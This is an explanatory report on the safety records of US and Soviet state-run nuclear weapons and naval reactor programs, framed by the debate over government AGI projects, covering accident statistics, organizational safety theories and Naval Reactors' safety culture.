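# Safety records of state-run nuclear weapons and naval reactor programs

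## The programs and what is asked of them

State-run nuclear programs are the weapons plants, laboratories, arsenals and naval reactors that governments have owned and directed since the 1940s. The United States began the first large one in 1942. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and Britain, France and China followed. Their safety records vary widely. The US Navy reports no reactor accident in more than 7,600 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), while the plutonium plants at Hanford in Washington State and Mayak in the Urals contaminated the land and rivers around them.

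These programs bear on whether a government manages catastrophic risk well when it runs a hazardous technology itself instead of licensing private firms to run it. People who debate artificial intelligence now often ask this question. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, describes the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons as ubiquitous in government rhetoric. In 2024, a congressional commission on US-China relations recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at every kind of mental work. OpenAI head Sam Altman has publicly mused that AGI might be better as a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, designs safeguards for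 such a project without endorsing it, and notes that the state has so far played a much smaller role in AI than it did in nuclear weapons.

Both sides of the debate over a government AGI project cite the nuclear precedent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *IV. The Project*, from the series Situational Awareness, argues that competing startups would race past safety problems and that democracies already keep their most powerful weapons under a single public chain of command, though he is not confident a government project would be competent. The essay *Whether governments will control AGI is important* argues that fewer independent developers means fewer chances for something to go wrong. On the other side, the trade publication OODA Loop calls the US Atomic Energy Commission a "cautionary tale against nationalization", and an article in Lawfare warns that a secret, centralized project would concentrate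 power and feed public suspicion.

Very little of this is based on accidents or contamination. Aschenbrenner's nuclear example is about who commands the weapons, and OODA Loop criticizes the commission for putting bombs ahead of cheap electricity. The safety record is separate evidence, and it is mixed. Two Department of Energy historians, Terrence Fehner and F. G. Gosling, argued in 1996 that the department had a stronger record on safety than on the environment.

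### Fission, plutonium and waste

Isotopes are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons, the uncharged particles in the nucleus. Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238 and about 0.7 percent uranium-235. By March 1940, physicists at Columbia and Minnesota had shown that uranium-235 is the isotope that slow neutrons split (Gosling, 2010, *The Manhattan Project*). This splitting, called fission, releases energy and usually two more neutrons. If on average at least one of those splits another nucleus, the chain reaction sustains itself, a state called criticality. A controlled chain reaction supplies steady heat. A bomb needs fast neutrons, because with slow ones the metal blows itself apart before much of it has split.

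The two ways to get material for a bomb are to separate uranium-235 from uranium-238, as the Manhattan Project did at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and to make plutonium, which also fissions readily, in a reactor. The *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, written by the US government, the University of Chicago and the chemical company DuPont and published by the B Reactor Museum Association, describes the second method. Each Hanford reactor, or "pile", was to hold about 200 tons of uranium in about 1,500 aluminum tubes running through 1,500 tons of graphite. The graphite slows the neutrons. Some of them split uranium-235 and keep the reaction going. Uranium-238 absorbs others and turns into neptunium and then, within days, into plutonium.

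The signatories expected only about one part in 4,000 of the uranium to become plutonium after three months in the pile, or half a pound per ton, along with a similar quantity of intensely radioactive by-products. Workers would keep the discharged metal under 16 feet of water for two months while the worst of the radioactivity died away. They would then dissolve it in acid and extract the plutonium through a series of chemical precipitations, working by remote control behind seven feet of concrete.

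The remaining liquid is high-level waste, which is corrosive, hot from its own decay, and too radioactive to pour into the river or the ground. The 1943 memorandum, written before the first Hanford reactor ran, called for storage space for 25 million gallons of waste solutions per year of full operation, and for keeping them indefinitely. The uranium in the waste was valuable, but the parties made no plan to recover it because developing a process would have taken effort away from making plutonium.

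The reactors also posed a more sudden danger. Each needed about 30,000 gallons of cooling water a minute, and even after the chain reaction stopped, decaying by-products would still give off heat, at first at around a tenth of the full-power rate. If the water failed for a few seconds and the neutron-absorbing control rods did not go in, the remaining water would start to boil within three seconds. Since water also absorbs neutrons, losing it would speed up the reaction, and burning uranium could send lethal smoke over the surrounding country. The planners specified two sets of pumps with independent power, emergency reservoirs, and safety rods meant to drop in 1.5 seconds. They also chose an isolated site because, in the memorandum's words, "No precautions will guarantee safety". No town of more than 1,000 people was within twenty miles of the operating area.

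Accounts of such hazards measure both activity and dose. Activity is the number of atoms that decay each second. One becquerel is one decay a second, and one curie, roughly the activity of a gram of radium, is 37 billion. The 1943 planners likened the radiation inside one working pile to that of 1,700 tons of radium, which converts roughly to more than a billion curies. Dose is the radiation a body absorbs, which the sievert weights for its effect on health. People receive a few thousandths of a sievert a year from natural sources. A few sieverts at once can kill, while the same total spread over decades mainly raises the risk of cancer. Curies alone do not determine anyone's dose, which also depends on the isotopes released, how long people stayed nearby, and whether they breathed, drank or ate the material.

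### The institutions

The American program has changed names several times but kept much of its structure. The Army's Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and had spent $2.2 billion by the end of the war, according to the Department of Energy. Congress then put the program under civilian control through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act created a five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and gave it title to all fissionable material in the country and to every plant able to make a bomb's worth in a reasonable time. The President was to decide each year how much the plants would produce. A second Act, in 1954, let private companies build power reactors under AEC license, which made the commission a regulator while it continued to make weapons. Congress passed a law separating the two jobs in 1974. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) traces that law's passage in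 detail.

| US body | Dates | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Engineer District | 1942–1946 | Built the first bombs, for the Army |
| Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) | Created 1946, in operation 1947–1975 | Made weapons; from 1954 also licensed private reactors |
| Naval Reactors | Since 1948 | Directs all US naval nuclear propulsion |
| Energy Research and Development Administration | 1975–1977 | Took over the AEC's weapons and development work |
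| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Since 1975 | Licenses and inspects private reactors |
| Department of Energy (DOE) | Since 1977 | Owns the weapons plants and national laboratories |
| National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | Since 2000 | The part of DOE that makes nuclear weapons |

Contractors have always done most of the work. The AEC kept the Manhattan Project's practice of hiring companies and universities to operate its sites. *Economy in Government Contracting*, an account from the commission's side, lists DuPont at the Savannah River plutonium plant, Carbide at Oak Ridge, and the University of California at the weapons laboratories in Los Alamos and Livermore. More recently, Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, counts over 95,000 contractors at DOE's laboratories, supervised "(at least theoretically!)" by some 14,000 federal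 officials, or about seven contractors per official.

Naval Reactors is part of both the Navy and the Department of Energy. Captain Hyman Rickover became head of the Navy's new nuclear power branch in August 1948, and by 1949 an agreement between the Navy and the AEC let him run the work for both. His successors have kept both roles, and the current director is an admiral who also serves as a deputy administrator of the NNSA. The Department of Energy's *The U.S. Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) counts 97 reactors in operation. Private firms do much of the work in this program too. A contractor operates its four government-owned laboratory sites, and two private shipyards build all the ships, but a small headquarters staff makes every major technical decision.

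The military holds most finished weapons. The 1946 Act gave the AEC the job of making bombs and let the President order their delivery to the armed forces, which have since flown, shipped, stored and guarded them. An accident with a bomb on an Air Force aircraft is therefore part of the safety records of both the Air Force and the agency that designed the bomb.

The Soviet Union put its program under one atomic ministry, which for most of the Cold War had a deliberately bland name, the Ministry of Medium Machine Building. State enterprises did the work that contractors such as DuPont and the University of California did in the United States. The ministry's main plants and laboratories were in closed cities, which were fenced, left off public maps and open to outsiders only with a permit. The plants, housing and local services all depended on the ministry, so residents had few independent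 people to ask about a hazard.

### What counts as state-run

A program is state-run if a government owns, funds and directs it, even if private contractors operate its sites. All three are required. Owning a program means holding title to the plants and the nuclear material, and funding it means paying the costs and bearing the losses. Directing it means deciding what the program makes, how much and by when, and making the final decision on major technical choices. A regulator that can forbid a company to start its reactor does not direct the company in this sense, because it cannot order the reactor built.

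Hanford is hard to classify as state-run because DuPont, a private company, designed, built and at first operated the plant. DuPont did not want the job. It had no experience of radioactivity, its people had spent three days reviewing the science in Chicago, and its president, Walter Carpenter, later called the conceivable losses "just appalling", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. The company accepted in December 1942 for a fee of one dollar.

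Hanford still meets all three conditions. The government chose the site, acquired the land, owned the plant and paid every cost. The Army's contracting officer cut the number of piles from the four first planned to three, after comparing how soon different numbers of piles could deliver enough plutonium for military use. University of Chicago scientists, working under government sponsorship, had to agree to DuPont's major technical decisions before the company acted on them. Under the 1943 memorandum, DuPont accepted no responsibility for harm to its employees or anyone else, and the government agreed to hold the company harmless. A later Department of Energy file describes DuPont and the university as indemnified agents of the government. The government still owned Hanford when DuPont signed up for another dollar to build the hydrogen bomb plant, though by then General Electric was operating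 the site, as Time reported in *How to Make a Buck*.

Credit and blame are also hard to assign in this case. DuPont brought its own safety tradition from a century of making gunpowder, so some of what went well at a state-run plant may have come from a private firm. However, the museum's evidence for how good that tradition was comes largely from a member of the du Pont family. In 1943 the government pressed for speed. When DuPont told officials that it would normally expect more and longer trial stages between laboratory and full-scale plant, they replied that the war left no time.

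By contrast, a private utility with a government license owns its reactor, raises the money and decides whether to build, so its plant is not state-run, however closely the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects it. Public support does not change that. The NRC's *Governing Legislation* includes a limit on what a licensee can owe for an accident, which shifts some of the risk away from the owner, but much less than DuPont's indemnity did.

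A government can still handle safety badly when it licenses a reactor rather than running it. *U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD* (Ponangi and Lutz, 2025) describes how the AEC handled a 1956 application from a group of utilities to build the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan. The AEC's own safety advisers warned that they lacked the information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. The commission withheld their report from Michigan's governor and from the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC. Its chairman attended the groundbreaking while the application was still under review, and the commission later granted the permit. Fermi 1 is not part of the record of state-run programs, but its licensing shows the conflict of interest that led Congress to break up the AEC.

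The breakup ended that conflict only for private reactors. The law requires any person who operates a reactor to have an NRC license, but its definition of "person" excludes DOE and its contractors, and the President can exempt the military. DOE approves its own reactors under its own rules. When the Army ran eight small reactors between 1957 and 1976, the operators sent the AEC a hazards report, and the commission reviewed it and gave administrative approval without public scrutiny.

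A reactor's owner does not determine who approves it. The armed forces' radiobiology institute runs a research reactor under an ordinary NRC license, while DOE authorizes some reactors developed by private companies. Ponangi and Lutz report that in August 2025 DOE took on the authorization of 11 projects from ten new reactor companies, under presidential orders to approve at least three test reactors by July 4, 2026.

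## What a safety record can and cannot show

A safety record is a count of harmful events compared with the amount of activity that could have produced them. An accident is an event that does serious damage, while an incident is one that breaks a safety rule or damages equipment without serious consequences. A near miss is an event that caused little or no harm but would have caused much more if one or a few remaining safeguards had failed. Deferred harm is damage that a program causes in normal operation and that others discover, pay for or suffer later.

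The boundaries between event categories are a matter of convention. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2016) describes two official schemes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced a seven-level scale in 1990 that runs from an "anomaly" at level 1 to a major release of radioactive material at level 7. A US federal rule covers all energy accidents and sets the threshold at one death or $50,000 of property damage, so an event that releases no radiation can qualify.

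The same program can look good by one measure and bad by another. In 1979 about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted, but the plant contained the radiation. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, an industry account, reports no harm to health or the environment. The accident was one of the worst in commercial nuclear power in terms of damage to the reactor, but it hardly counts in terms of injuries. The US nuclear arsenal has never had an accidental nuclear explosion, yet crews have dropped and lost bombs. A count of accidents also leaves out the filling of tanks with high-level waste at Hanford, because that was routine work.

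An accident rate also depends on the choice of denominator. The Department of Energy gives two for the naval program, 177 million miles steamed and 7,600 reactor-years. Miles are a poor measure because a reactor can overheat in port. Reactor-years are better because they measure the time during which an accident could have happened, but they give a small submarine reactor at low power the same weight as a large power station at full output. For bombs, the most useful denominator might be the number of times crews moved or flew them, which governments have rarely published.

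### Zero accidents in 7,600 reactor-years

A program with no accidents can still be dangerous. Suppose accidents happen independently at a constant rate of *r* per reactor-year. Over *T* reactor-years the expected number is *rT*, and the Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare random events, gives the chance of seeing none as e^(−*rT*). This chance falls to 5 percent when *rT* equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. For the Navy's 7,600 reactor-years, that rate is 3/7,600, or about one accident in 2,500 reactor-years. Any higher rate would produce no accidents less than 5 percent of the time, so statisticians call this figure the 95 percent upper bound. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the same rule to surgeons who have not yet had a serious complication with a procedure.

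The upper bound is not a best estimate, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper, warns that treating it as one can backfire in later calculations. The paper favors Bayesian methods, which start from a prior (a statement of how likely each possible rate seemed beforehand) and update it with the data. Different priors meant to express ignorance can give different estimates. If every rate seemed equally likely at the start, the Navy's record gives an average estimate of one accident in 7,600 reactor-years. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives one in 15,200. The paper advises using whatever information is available, and for naval reactors the obvious source is the world's nuclear power stations.

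By January 2026 the IAEA had counted 20,551 reactor-years at the world's nuclear power stations. The World Nuclear Association lists three "significant" accidents over that history: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. That is one in about 6,850 reactor-years. At that rate, the Navy's 7,600 reactor-years would bring an average of 1.1 accidents. A fleet exactly as risky as the power stations would therefore have a chance of e^(−1.1), or about 33 percent, of matching the Navy's record of none.

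Naval reactors may well be safer than that, but the absence of accidents is weak evidence that they are. To bring the 95 percent upper bound below the commercial rate, the Navy would need about 20,500 reactor-years without an accident. With its present 97 reactors, reaching that total would take more than 130 further years.

The result also depends heavily on which commercial events count. Elsewhere on its page, the World Nuclear Association counts only two "major" accidents, leaving out Three Mile Island. Rose and Sweeting count four core melts in power reactors up to the end of 2011, including a 1967 accident near Dumfries in Scotland. The physicist M. V. Ramana, quoted in *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments* by the campaign group WISE International, counts wrecked reactors instead of events and gets five, three of them at Fukushima. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about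 the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten events that damaged a reactor core. The table below applies the rate from each count to the Navy's 7,600 reactor-years.

| What counts | Number | Reactor-years | Expected in 7,600 | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Major" accidents (World Nuclear Association) | 2 | 20,551 | 0.7 | 48% |
| "Significant" accidents (World Nuclear Association) | 3 | 20,551 | 1.1 | 33% |
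| Core melts in power reactors (Rose and Sweeting) | 4 | 14,766 | 2.1 | 13% |
| Wrecked reactors (Ramana, in WISE International) | 5 | about 15,000 | 2.5 | 8% |
| Any core damage (Visualizing Energy) | 10 | about 19,000 | 4.0 | 2% |

The Navy's record is unremarkable if the commercial count is two accidents. If the count is ten, the record is fairly strong evidence of a safer fleet, provided that the Navy would have reported minor core damage as an accident. Such small counts also leave the commercial rate uncertain. If three is the right count, the 95 percent confidence interval for that rate implies a chance of a clean naval record anywhere from 4 to 80 percent.

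All of these figures rest on the assumptions that accidents are independent, that their rate is constant and that the reactors are comparable, and none of these quite holds. One tsunami wrecked three reactors at Fukushima, so most analysts count a single accident there. Naval reactors share designs and training, so one hidden flaw could affect dozens of ships. Rates also change. Rose and Sweeting found that the yearly chance of a known incident or accident at a power reactor fell from 0.01 in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010, although the shorter of the two lists they used showed no clear trend.

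Naval reactors are smaller than those in power stations and spend much of their time at low power or in port, but they also go to sea in warships that can collide or sink. These differences make their safety records harder to compare. Such a comparison is also not one between government and private industry, because the Soviet state owned and ran Chernobyl.

### Near misses

History is too short to measure very small risks, so engineers also calculate them. They trace the combinations of failures that could melt a core and estimate how likely each is. According to the World Nuclear Association, US regulators require a calculated core damage frequency no higher than one in 10,000 reactor-years, and the best plants now operating are calculated at about one in a million. Confirming even the first figure by experience would take 30,000 reactor-years without core damage.

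The calculations look optimistic where they can be checked against experience. A US government study in 1975 put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 reactor-years, while Rose and Sweeting's count implies one in 3,700. The book chapter *General Conclusions* counts eleven core melts in 14,400 reactor-years and puts the historical rate at 10 to 100 times the calculated one.

The sample is even smaller for nuclear war. At least two countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and none has started a nuclear war by accident in those 77 years. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the annual risk is 3/77, or about 4 percent. The record cannot rule out a risk that high, even though it would probably lead to a war within a few decades.

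Near misses are far more common than catastrophes, so they offer evidence sooner, but people draw opposite conclusions from them. The World Nuclear Association concludes from Three Mile Island that a meltdown need not endanger the public, because the molten fuel got only 15 millimeters into the bottom of the steel reactor vessel before it froze. The same page reports that for months afterward people assumed the core had not melted. Another reading is that the plant's staff had lost track of the state of their reactor and the last barriers happened to be strong enough, unlike those at Fukushima.

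Whether a program avoided accidents through luck or good design depends on how reliable its last safeguard was. Imagine a program with 20 near misses, each of which left one safeguard standing. If that safeguard fails one time in ten, the chance of getting through all 20 is 0.9^20, or 12 percent, and the program was lucky. If it fails one time in a thousand, the chance is 98 percent, and the program avoided an accident because of its design. The number of near misses is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires testing the safeguard.

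Both explanations are often partly true. In *Interview with Eric Schlosser*, Drollette (2023) asked Schlosser, a journalist who wrote a history of nuclear weapons accidents, why no bomb had ever gone off by mistake. Schlosser credited the skill of the weapons designers, military discipline, and "sheer luck".

### Normal accidents and high reliability

Two schools of research disagree about whether organizations can keep such risks down. The sociologist Charles Perrow founded the first, normal accident theory, with *Normal Accidents* in 1984. It concerns complex systems, whose parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot readily see. These systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that each step follows quickly from the last, leaving little time to stop and think. Several small faults can therefore combine and spread before anyone understands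 what is happening. The essay *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow on Three Mile Island: "The system caused the accident, not the operators."

"Normal" here means built into the system. Perrow expected such accidents to happen eventually, though not often, however good the managers were. He wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons. Others accept much of his diagnosis but are less pessimistic. The essay cites Nancy Leveson, a systems engineer who analyzes the same kind of accident but has more confidence that engineers can prevent it.

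The second school began with organizations that seemed to be exceptions. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, studied flight operations on US aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a crowded deck. Their Berkeley group also studied air traffic control and the electricity grid of Pacific Gas and Electric, including its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* summarizes the puzzle La Porte and Paula Consolini posed in 1991, that these organizations were far more reliable than theories of organization implied was possible.

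The psychologist Karl Weick later joined the research and, with Kathleen Sutcliffe, described five habits that such organizations share. As *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* summarizes them, staff look hard for failures, distrust simple explanations, watch operations closely, prepare to recover from surprises, and let the person who knows most about a problem decide what to do. They treat a close call as a sign that something is wrong. The school predicts that an organization with these habits can run a hazardous system for long periods with very few serious failures.

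The schools disagree about authority, among other things. Perrow argued that complexity calls for people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling calls for strict central control, and that no organization can have both. The carrier researchers think they saw both. Rochlin and colleagues noted "with some surprise" how flexibly the crew worked from day to day inside a steep formal hierarchy. They had expected constant formal orders and strict adherence to the rules.

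High-reliability researchers and Perrow also disagree about backup systems and learning. The researchers hold that duplicate equipment and cross-checks can make a reliable whole out of unreliable parts, and that staff learn from small errors before large ones happen. Perrow argues that each backup adds parts that can interact in unexpected ways, and that it may hide a fault or lead managers to run the system harder. Staff who fear blame may conceal their errors, and even honest investigators can draw the wrong lesson from a confusing event.

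In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested high-reliability theory against normal accident theory. He chose the US nuclear arsenal because it looked like a success for the high-reliability school, with strict discipline, ample money and no accidental war. If that school was right, the archives should have shown few serious close calls and prompt learning from them. Using formerly classified records, Sagan found many such close calls, including false alarms in the systems built to warn of attack. In some cases, a safety measure had created the danger. He concluded that normal accident theory fitted the evidence better.

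Members of the high-reliability school reply that they never claimed reliable organizations make no errors. Schulman (2021) writes that error is still possible, "if not an ongoing fact of life", in organizations that run hazardous systems, and that some of them achieve high reliability by planning for it. On this view, a long list of close calls does not refute the theory, because the question is why so few of them became disasters.

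That is a fair reply, but it makes the dispute harder to settle. Followers of Perrow can say of any clean record that the accident has yet to come, and high-reliability researchers can attribute any accident to the organization having lost its good habits. Their narrower claims, such as that backup systems cause trouble or that staff report mistakes, are easier to check.

The high-reliability studies also have a selection problem. The researchers chose organizations that already had good records, so they could not tell whether less reliable ones had the same habits. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the units they studied belonged to larger organizations and did not necessarily represent them. On the carriers, the researchers studied flight operations, so readers can learn little about the reactors from their work.

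### Who counts, and what they publish

Both schools depend on honest reports of small failures, and so does any count of zero accidents. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, suggests two questions about a trial that found no harm. The first is how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and the second is how many patients they followed and for how long. The Navy has a good answer to the second question, but its answer to the first is less satisfying because the program that runs the reactors also compiles their record. When the Department of Energy says that the reactors have not harmed health or the environment, it cites annual reports that the program has published since the 1960s.

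Incomplete reporting weakens the statistics. If the public heard of only half of all naval reactor accidents, the upper bound on the accident rate would double, to about one in 1,270 reactor-years. If it heard of none, 7,600 reactor-years without a reported accident would be no evidence of safety. Complete concealment of a large release seems unlikely, since these ships visit more than 150 ports in over 50 foreign countries and dependencies. Core damage that stayed inside a submarine would be easier to conceal.

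Commercial records also have gaps. Governments must tell the IAEA about events at level 2 or above, but the public can see those reports for only 12 months. Rose and Sweeting therefore relied on two unofficial lists, The Guardian's, with 24 events, and the energy scholar Benjamin Sovacool's, with 99. On Sovacool's list, the United States had more than three times as many accidents as the rate in other countries would predict. Rose and Sweeting could not tell whether American reactors were more dangerous or Americans were better at finding out about accidents.

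The same ambiguity affects an organization's own figures. One hospital program that adopted high-reliability methods reported that its serious safety events fell to zero over nine years. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* expresses some disbelief at that result, partly because an event counted only if it departed from the "standard of care", which leaves room for judgment. An organization that encourages staff to report mistakes will record more of them, at least at first, while one that punishes mistakes may record very few.

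Classification can also keep an event secret from the people who would learn most from it. The Pentagon's official list has 32 nuclear weapons accidents, but a declassified Defense Department document that Schlosser obtained lists about 1,000 accidents and incidents between 1957 and 1967 alone. He showed it to Bob Peurifoy and Bill Stevens, who had been the leading safety engineers at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, during the Cold War. Neither had seen it before, and they had never heard of many of the events in it.

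## Safety culture in the US Naval Reactors program

A safety culture is the shared habits and rules that determine whether an organization's staff report, question and correct hazards. Naval Reactors is the standard American example of a strong one. Even a training error there can lead to a formal report of a reactor problem, and the director gets a copy of every such report. By contrast, Sandia's leading safety engineers never heard about many accidents with the nuclear weapons they worked on.

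### The record

The Department of Energy's totals through the end of 2024 are 97 reactors, 7,600 reactor-years and 177 million miles. At the end of 2025, the fleet had 69 submarines and 12 aircraft carriers, according to *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson, 2026).

Workers at those facilities received an average of 0.005 rem (0.05 millisieverts) in 2025, about 2 percent of what people typically get from natural sources in a year. The average rose from 0.004 rem in 2024 because workers were taking an old training reactor in New York out of service. These averages exclude ships' crews and shipyard workers. Mueller and colleagues report that nobody in the program as a whole has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979. The program adopted an annual limit of 5 rem in 1967, and federal rules made the same limit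 binding in 1994.

The Department of Energy cites two studies in which university researchers found no cancer risk linked to radiation: a 2022 Johns Hopkins study of more than 370,000 shipyard workers and a 2001 New York University study of more than 85,000 submariners. Any extra cancers would be hard to detect at such low doses, so the studies are better evidence against large unreported doses than against small effects.

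The program's claim that it has had no reactor accidents and no harmful releases depends on what counts as an accident. The closest thing to a definition of "reactor accident" comes from GAO (1991), the auditing arm of Congress, which counted a nuclear accident as significant if it resulted in "fuel degradation", or damage to the fuel. GAO applied that test to the program's prototypes, which are land-based reactors used to test designs and train crews. NASA (2003), which studied the program for its own use, reproduced a pyramid that Naval Reactors uses in training. A reactor accident is at the top, and incidents, near misses and minor deficiencies are below it. NASA's equivalent of a reactor accident would be the loss of a space shuttle.

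The claim of zero reactor accidents covers only wrecked cores and harmful releases of radioactivity. It excludes the program's unexpected reactor shutdowns, its leaks of slightly radioactive water, and the sinking of two of the Navy's nuclear submarines.

### Rickover and the order that followed him

Rickover had two jobs, one for the AEC and one for the Navy. For the AEC he directed reactor research and hired Westinghouse and General Electric to do it. For the Navy he was responsible for putting the reactors into ships. He wrote that responsibility "can only reside and inhere in a single individual", and he left little room for the blame-shifting that is possible in most large projects, where one organization designs a machine, another buys it and a third operates it.

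The Navy also moved quickly under this arrangement. The submarine Nautilus went to sea in 1955, less than seven years after Rickover took over the Navy's nuclear power branch. He kept the job for more than 33 years and was responsible for both the schedule and the safety of the reactors, a combination that failed at the AEC's weapons plants.

Rickover retired on January 31, 1982, and President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 the next day, according to *History of Naval Reactors*. Congress later wrote the order into law. The order kept the joint office and made it responsible for every stage of a reactor's life, from research to disposal. The director is a four-star admiral who serves eight years, the longest chartered term of any military post, and can go directly to the Secretary of the Navy.

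A long term gives the director a reason to care about problems that develop slowly. A director who postpones a repair for two years will probably still be in office if the part fails. But the law does not require directors to serve the full term. Admiral John Richardson took over in 2012 and left in 2015 to become Chief of Naval Operations.

The program is also responsible for disposing of its reactors. It has recycled 135 nuclear-powered warships and sent 144 emptied reactor compartments to Hanford for burial, so its engineers have to consider how a reactor will be dismantled when they design it. Hanford's wartime planners, by contrast, put off deciding what to do with the waste. NASA found that Naval Reactors engineers expected to answer for their recommendations for the rest of their careers, and many did stay with the program that long.

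The program relies on contractors as heavily as the rest of the Department of Energy. In 2003 it had about 620 staff in headquarters and field offices, and its two laboratories employed about 5,500 people, or nearly nine for each official. Poneman counts a ratio of seven to one across the department's laboratories. But the program's officials had more technical knowledge. About 300 of the 380 people at headquarters were engineers, and every manager, including the one in charge of public communications, had training in nuclear engineering or a related field.

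The main contractors also had little reason to hurry, because their contracts paid their costs and a fixed fee, with no bonus. The companies have changed several times, from General Electric and Westinghouse in 1991 to a subsidiary of Fluor today, so it is hard to credit the record to any one of them.

### Forgiving reactors and selected crews

Rickover chose the pressurized-water reactor, a forgiving design in which the water that cools the fuel also slows the neutrons. If the water gets hotter, it expands and slows fewer of them, so the chain reaction weakens without anyone touching a control. In the graphite reactors at Hanford, by contrast, losing water sped up the reaction. Rickover also tried a reactor cooled by liquid metal in the submarine Seawolf, but dropped the design after a few years at sea.

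Later designs have changed slowly. The program's rule is to keep an existing design or procedure unless a change brings a clear benefit. The fuel must withstand battle shock, and the water that touches it circulates in an all-welded loop, separate from the steam that drives the ship. The designers also limit alarms to those that require the crew to respond. By NASA's account, more than 50 alarms were active at Three Mile Island before the accident began, and about 100 more then went off.

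These choices matter for the dispute between Perrow and the high-reliability school over tightly coupled systems. NASA judged that naval reactors have large margins and long response times, so a failure is unlikely to cause major damage quickly, while failures on the space shuttle left much less time to respond. If so, Naval Reactors avoided accidents partly by building less tightly coupled machines. This fits Perrow's diagnosis and makes the program weaker evidence that good habits alone can keep a tightly coupled system safe.

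The program is unusually selective about its crews. Two senior engineers interview every officer who applies to operate a reactor, and then the director interviews the applicant and decides whether to accept them. Officers and enlisted sailors spend 24 weeks in the classroom and another 24 weeks training on a working reactor before they join a ship, where they must qualify again. Most operators must requalify every two years. Once a year, a board of four to seven people comes aboard for two or three days to examine the engineering department, question sailors and watch them handle simulated emergencies.

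GAO compared the qualifications required of shift supervisors at the program's prototype reactors with those required at commercial nuclear power stations. The program required a technical degree and at least five years of training, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required a high school diploma and four years of experience and training at a nuclear plant.

### From a wrong fuse to the director

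In one incident at a prototype reactor, an instructor told a student to clean and inspect some fuses. The student pulled out the wrong ones, which briefly cut the power and caused the reactor to shut down automatically (a scram). GAO found that the incident had no safety consequences, and the student received more training.

After an incident, the officer on watch would first put the plant in a safe condition. Soon afterward, everyone involved would meet for a "critique" to establish what happened without assigning blame. A serious event would also lead to a second meeting to look for causes under four headings: procedures, material, personnel and design. More than one can apply; for example, a sailor may have skipped a step, and the fuses may also have had confusing labels.

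The crew would then write a report that included their plan to prevent a repeat. If the problem were serious enough to rank as an incident, the captain's report would go directly to the director. Headquarters engineers would review the plan, and other ships would receive the report so their crews could check their fuses.

If engineers decided that every ship needed new labels, one of the laboratories would write a recommendation without first asking headquarters what it wanted to hear. The recommendation would have to include any dissenting opinion and the reasons for rejecting it. An engineer at headquarters would write a reply and send it to every section concerned. The director would get a pink copy at the same time and could put the letter on hold. Any engineer who could not resolve a disagreement with colleagues would write a formal dissent, and the director would hear both sides before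 deciding. After the change, headquarters would check that it had worked.

Naval Reactors puts a lot of work into even a fuse, on the reasoning that large accidents grow out of small faults that nobody corrected. In a course for future captains, one instructor talks about millions of curies of radioactivity and another about trillionths of a curie, to teach them that controlling tiny amounts keeps them from having to deal with huge ones.

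Staff seem to report small things. The nine prototypes generated more than 12,000 incident reports in 247 reactor-years, or nearly one a week for each reactor. GAO read over 1,700 of them and found mostly blown fuses, loose wires and mistakes by trainees. But these were training sites where instructors watched the students, and a crew alone at sea may find it easier to hide a mistake.

The program's resident representatives work at its laboratories and shipyards but belong to headquarters staff. In 2003 there were about 70 at each laboratory and between 6 and 20 at each shipyard. They visit any shift unannounced, can stop unsafe work, and write to the director every two weeks. From 1988 to 1990 the field offices carried out 919 audits of environmental, health and safety work. Ship captains also write to the director, every three months when their ships are operating and every month during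 maintenance.

The rules on dissent are meant to catch errors that nobody has noticed. If everyone agrees on an important decision, managers are supposed to look for the case against it. Admiral Frank Bowman, the director at the time of NASA's study, said he was uncomfortable when he heard no differing opinions. By 2003, more than 5,000 of the program's people had also attended a seminar on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger and why managers need to seek out minority views.

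The reactor safety section is one of about 25 sections at Naval Reactors headquarters and has no veto. If the director overrules its objections, nobody else in the process can stop the decision.

### What outside reviewers found

GAO (1980) looked into 17 allegations by two former instructors at the program's prototype in Windsor, Connecticut, including that valves leaked and that frequent malfunctions shut the plant down. Although the program invites dissent, at least these two employees felt they had to take their concerns elsewhere.

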